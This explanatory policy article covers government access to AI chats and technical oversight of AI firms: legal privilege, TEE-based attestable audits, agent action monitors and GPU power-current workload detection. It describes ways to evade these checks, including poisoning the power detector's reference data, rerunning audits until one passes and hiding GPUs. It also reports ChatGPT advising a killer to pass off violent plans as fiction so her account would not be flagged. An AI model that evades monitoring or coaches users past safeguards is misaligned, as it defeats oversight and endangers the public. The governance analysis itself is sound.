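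People rarely learn that an agency bought their data, so few can sue. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would require a court order for much of this data. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, and the Senate never voted on it.

Chats are safer from this than location data is. The Stored Communications Act generally bars a service from disclosing the content of its users' messages, with listed exceptions such as emergencies, but it does not bind everyone who might get a copy. If the nurse installed a browser extension that recorded what she typed, its maker could sell the text to a broker, who could resell it. Encryption on the AI company's servers would not protect her, because the extension reads her question before the browser encrypts it.

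### A privilege for AI chats?

Sam Altman argued on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025 that conversations with an AI should have the same protection as conversations with a therapist. They currently have no such protection. Such a privilege would go further than a warrant requirement. Police with probable cause can take an ordinary diary, but a court normally cannot make a therapist reveal what a patient said, however useful it would be.

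Congress could create such a privilege, and in principle the courts could too. Federal rules let judges develop privileges through case law, which is how the Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in 1996. The Court reasoned that treatment fails if patients hold back. People tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, so the same argument applies to chatbots to some extent.

There are good objections to legal privilege for chatbot conversations. A therapist has a licence to lose and a duty to the patient, while a chatbot company owes its users only what its terms promise, and its reviewers already report some chats to the police. Privilege would also cover far too much without a definition of which chats count, since most people's histories are full of recipes and homework. OpenAI also has its own interest in privilege, because chat logs are evidence against it in the New York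 Times case. A narrow privilege for people seeking medical, psychological or legal help, including the nurse who asked about being sacked, seems defensible if it has an exception for threats like the one for therapists.

Privilege controls what a court may hear. It would not stop an intelligence agency from collecting and reading a conversation, and users could easily lose the privilege. In July 2026, Claude conversations appeared in Google results because users had created public links to them, according to Mondaq's *The Claude Transcript Problem*.

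### What only a law can do

Encryption cannot protect data once an agency holds a readable copy, but laws can still limit what the agency does with it. If the police lawfully obtained the nurse's chats while investigating a theft at her hospital, and then cleared her, a law could make them delete the chats and forbid them to show them to her employer or the tax office. The rules on searching section 702 data are limits of this kind. Recorded searches fell in 2024, the year Congress tightened those rules, which suggests that the rules change behaviour when somebody checks.

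Laws can also punish violations, but their record here is poor. Prosecutors charged nobody for running the phone-records programme or for misleading Congress about it, but they charged Snowden with revealing it.

To get a remedy, victims of surveillance usually have to prove that the government spied on them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to section 702, by five votes to four, because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that anyone had intercepted their messages. In 2020 another appeals court found the phone-records programme illegal in the case of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver convicted of sending money to a Somali militant group, but upheld his conviction. Companies can sue more easily because they know what the government has done to them. Anthropic, for example, challenged its blacklisting in court, winning one case and losing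 another.

### China's intelligence law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support and assist state intelligence work, and to keep its secrets. American orders under section 702 also compel companies to help and to stay silent. The two systems differ in how far a company can object. In 2008 Yahoo fought an order under the law that preceded section 702, in secret and under threat of fines of $250,000 a day. It lost, but papers from the case became public in 2014.

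A Chinese AI company has no independent court to turn to, since the Communist Party controls both the judges and the intelligence agencies. Some scholars of Chinese law think foreign officials exaggerate the significance of article 7, which is short and vague. The same statute requires the agencies to respect people's rights, but no outside body can enforce that requirement. China's legislature is also unlikely to let an intelligence power lapse because it distrusts the official in charge, as the US House did in June.

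## Can a government check an AI company without reading chats or copying weights?

Encryption and split keys keep officials out of model weights and user data whatever their reasons for seeking access. Some of those reasons are good, and a design that ignores them is unlikely to win political support.

### The case against locking the state out

Police say they are losing evidence, and in a joint declaration the European Police Chiefs asked technology companies to keep the ability to hand over the data of suspected criminals "in response to a lawful authority with strong safeguards and oversight". eucrim's *Law Enforcement Experts* dates the declaration to April 2024 and lists the crimes that concerned the chiefs, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, human trafficking and murder. The chiefs also called it crucial that companies can look for illegal and harmful activity on their own initiative,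 which can mean scanning the messages of people who are not suspected of a crime.

The Tumbler Ridge shooting in February 2026 shows how access to a suspect's data can help investigators. The killer murdered eight people and then shot herself, so nobody could question her. Canadian police said every company they had sent a request to had complied, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*. If none of those companies had stored anything, detectives could have relied only on her own devices and the people who knew her.

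When a company publishes a score for how safely its model behaves, outsiders cannot tell whether the score came from the model on sale or whether the company changed the model afterwards. For this reason IFP, a US think tank, warns that evaluations without access to the model risk being ineffective. Giving testers the model would solve the problem, but they would then have the company's most valuable property. Under Executive Order 14409, the testers include the National Security Agency.

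Elected governments also object to depending on what a company chooses to show them. Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" report a danger to the police, so OpenAI alone decided whether to report the Tumbler Ridge killer's account. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned the company's executives and concluded that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and its interactions with the killer, and in September ordered it to produce them. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

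A government can check a company's conduct without reading more chats. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) opposes forcing companies to report users and argues that companies should instead disclose their processes and be judged by whether they followed them. Canada's Bill C-34, still before Parliament in September, would make AI companies publish safety plans. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, Bruno (2026) adds that the value of a plan depends on the evidence behind it.

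### An auditor that reads everything and reports one result

Whether a company followed a stated process depends largely on what its software did, and there are ways to prove that while keeping the data hidden. Ordinary attestation isn't enough when the software or the model is secret, because an inspector learns only that something with a certain fingerprint is running in the trusted execution environment (TEE).

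Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, adds a program called the auditor, whose code is public although the material it examines is private. Suppose a regulator wants to know how well a model resists prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack the model. The check would go like this:

1. The regulator publishes the test settings. Anyone can compile the auditor's public code and compute its fingerprint.
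2. The company loads its weights into a TEE that is running the auditor.
3. The auditor computes a fingerprint of the weights, runs the test and gets a result, such as 97 attacks resisted out of 100.
4. The chip signs a report that ties together the fingerprints of the auditor and the weights, the settings and the result. The company sends the regulator this report and keeps the weights.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and checks that the auditor and settings are the right ones.
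6. When the public uses the model, the server computes the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes it in its own attestation. If the two fingerprints match, the model on sale is the model that took the test.

If the private material is source code, a second public program compiles it inside a TEE and certifies which finished program came from it.

A company can still run many audits and show only the ones it passes. If a test involves chance and a bad model passes it one time in ten, a company that runs it 20 times has an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one pass. Imamura argues that regulators should prescribe the settings instead of accepting any certificate a company submits. Those settings would need to fix the random choices too, so that repeating the test gives the same result.

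The signature's reliability also depends on the chip resisting physical attacks that let someone forge attestations. Imamura therefore wants a neutral party to host the machine and suggests cloud companies. An American cloud company may well be neutral between a developer and a European regulator, but its neutrality is less clear when the inspector is the US government.

### Which audits have run

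Imamura's working version ran inside an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE) and checked a Python script for security flaws, but the version for model weights is only a sketch.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran tests on a language model using *Attestable Audits*, a design from the University of Cambridge. The company hides its weights from the auditor, and the auditor hides the test questions from the company, which could otherwise train the model to pass. One overall score goes into a public log, and users can check that the model answering them is the one that received that score.

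The team ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit inside a trusted execution environment. The environment had no GPU, so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of 12 cents. The compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the fuller version on the GPU answered 58.9 per cent correctly. A regulator who tested the compressed version would therefore be testing a slightly different model from the one on sale.

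Confidential GPUs remove much of the slowdown. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel TEE with an Nvidia H100 to produce signed proofs about training, fine-tuning, testing and chat sessions, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. The extra work took less than 11 per cent of the time for common operations. It took much longer when the data was too big for the TEE's memory, because the data then sits on an ordinary disk, where somebody could swap records, and the TEE has to fingerprint each record as it reads it. Analysing one large collection of books this way took 577 minutes instead of 332.

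### Enforcing rules where the model runs

An audit covers a model before release. To catch misuse afterwards, companies now store chats and search them. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) proposes enforcing the rules inside the inference process instead. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI, but MIRI has not adopted its position.

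Access checks and safety filters would screen every request, and a log would record facts about its processing. The trusted execution environment (TEE) would measure all of this software. If a filter flagged a chat, another private AI system would decide what to do about it. An inspector would review the code and request attestations from the servers to confirm that the rules were running, without seeing what anybody wrote.

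Nobody has built this kind of check for a large chatbot. *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that Google's and Amazon's model services did not offer inference inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) through their APIs, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document any such option. It estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it.

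Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, built a smaller system that shows how the monitoring could work. It monitors AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as e-mail. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planning model turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, and the monitor blocks all other actions. A separate AI model judges whether sending personal data would break EU privacy law or US health-privacy law.

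In tests with simulated tools, the exact checks made no mistakes. The AI judge blocked every unlawful disclosure attempted by two of the three agents but only 81.8 per cent of those attempted by the third, and it wrongly blocked between 4 and 10 per cent of lawful disclosures. The monitor added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

The regulator receives a signed record of every action, including the ones the monitor blocked. If the nurse asked such an agent to write to her union, the record would include the call that sent the message. That is acceptable in a test with invented users, but on a public service it would be surveillance.

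### Checking what the chips are doing

A government may also want to know whether a data centre that claims only to answer users is secretly training a new model. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether electric current alone could reveal this. Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Software then learned the pattern of the work the operator had declared and flagged anything different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary answers, typically within three seconds, without reading any of the data being processed.

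It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with a sensor on each of 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour.

An operator can also contaminate the reference recording of declared work. The software sets its alarm level so that 5 per cent of this recording would exceed it. If training makes up 5 per cent of the recording, the level rises until training looks normal. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 genuine samples of declared work hid one kind of disguised training completely, without triggering extra alarms.

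More ambitious proposals would change the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a security processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, that could prove how much computing went into a model or enforce a limit on that amount. IFP wants a three-year, $30 million programme to build a prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates power monitoring and physical inspection as usable now, but on-chip metering and off-switches as needing more research.

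| Design | What an inspector would learn | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Imamura | Results of published checks | Tested on a Python script |
| Schnabl and colleagues | One score per test | Tested on a compressed 8-billion-parameter model |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Signed facts about training, tests or chats | Tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters |
| Duddu and colleagues | Every action an agent took or tried | Tested on 8–14-billion-parameter models with simulated tools |
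| Kimpson | Whether a GPU is doing undeclared work | Tested on one GPU |
| Gloria Z | That the required filters ran | Proposal |
| *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* | Computing used, and obedience to set limits | Proposal |

### A hostile government would write the rule

This machinery proves that a rule ran, whether the rule is good or bad. A government could require chip-signed proof that every chatbot reports people planning a massacre, and a year later require the same kind of proof that every chatbot reports people planning a strike.

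It could even make the bad rule easier to enforce. A company under pressure today can interpret an instruction narrowly or carry it out slowly, but it could not do so if every server had to prove that it runs the state's filter before it may operate. Rules enforced by chips could be misused too. IFP lists updatable rules as a necessary feature because policy will change, but whoever signs the updates could turn a limit on dangerous training into a ban on a disfavoured company.

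*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that these chips could make oversight more private, transparent and multilateral than it would otherwise be. That is persuasive if inspectors would otherwise copy weights, but if there would otherwise be no inspection, the chips give the state a power it did not have. Gloria Z, who counts mass surveillance in the name of AI safety among the worst possible outcomes, suggests that auditors could use the same checks to verify that a government is not misusing AI. They could do so if the government let them check its machines.

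### Three safeguards compared

Under Imamura's design, the audit settings are public, so anyone could see a filter for strikes. But the published description of an AI filter may not match what it flags. Publishing test questions would also let companies train on them, which is why Schnabl and colleagues keep theirs secret. Judges or opposition legislators could examine secret questions, but there is much less justification for hiding the list of things a filter reports to the police.

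Chips and servers could accept a new rule only if, say, three of five key holders in different countries signed it. This would stop a single government from quietly changing an international rule, but that government could still outlaw any machine that did not also run its national rule, signed with its own key. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating an audit on different makers' trusted execution environments makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because breaking any one of them exposes the data.

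The auditor's code can restrict its output to one score or a monthly count of blocked requests. The number of questions also needs a limit, because a government that could ask any yes-or-no question about a billion users' records could single out one person with 30 questions (2³⁰ is just over a billion).

The limit on reporting protects the nurse most, because a monthly count cannot contain her name. But the limit would not stop the filter from refusing to discuss strikes with her. People need to see the rule or test the service themselves to expose that kind of censorship.

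### Problems without an answer yet

An automatic rule has to recognise danger, which it may be unable to do. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford quoted in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, says current technology cannot reliably tell a novelist inventing a murder from somebody planning one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in behaviour across several sessions, which a service cannot detect if it keeps no record of past conversations. According to a Mother Jones investigation described by Narcity, ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge killer to present violent scenarios as fiction so that her new account would not be flagged.

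Inspectors also have no reliable way to find undeclared computers. An attestation covers one virtual machine, and the operator could start another on the same hardware without the filters. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre hiding 100 of its 10,000 GPUs could use them to reach, in about 100 days, the training limit in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. The chip makers' keys are an equally hard problem, because anyone who controls them can sign a false result for any of the TEE designs.

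The police chiefs' request for suspects' data remains mostly unmet, because detectives investigating a murder need the suspect's actual words, and a proof that a filter ran does not provide them. The European Commission has asked an expert group to find ways to give police lawful access to encrypted data without weakening security, with conclusions due by 2026. Until someone finds a way, a service that cannot read its users' chats cannot give them to police, even in a case like Tumbler Ridge.
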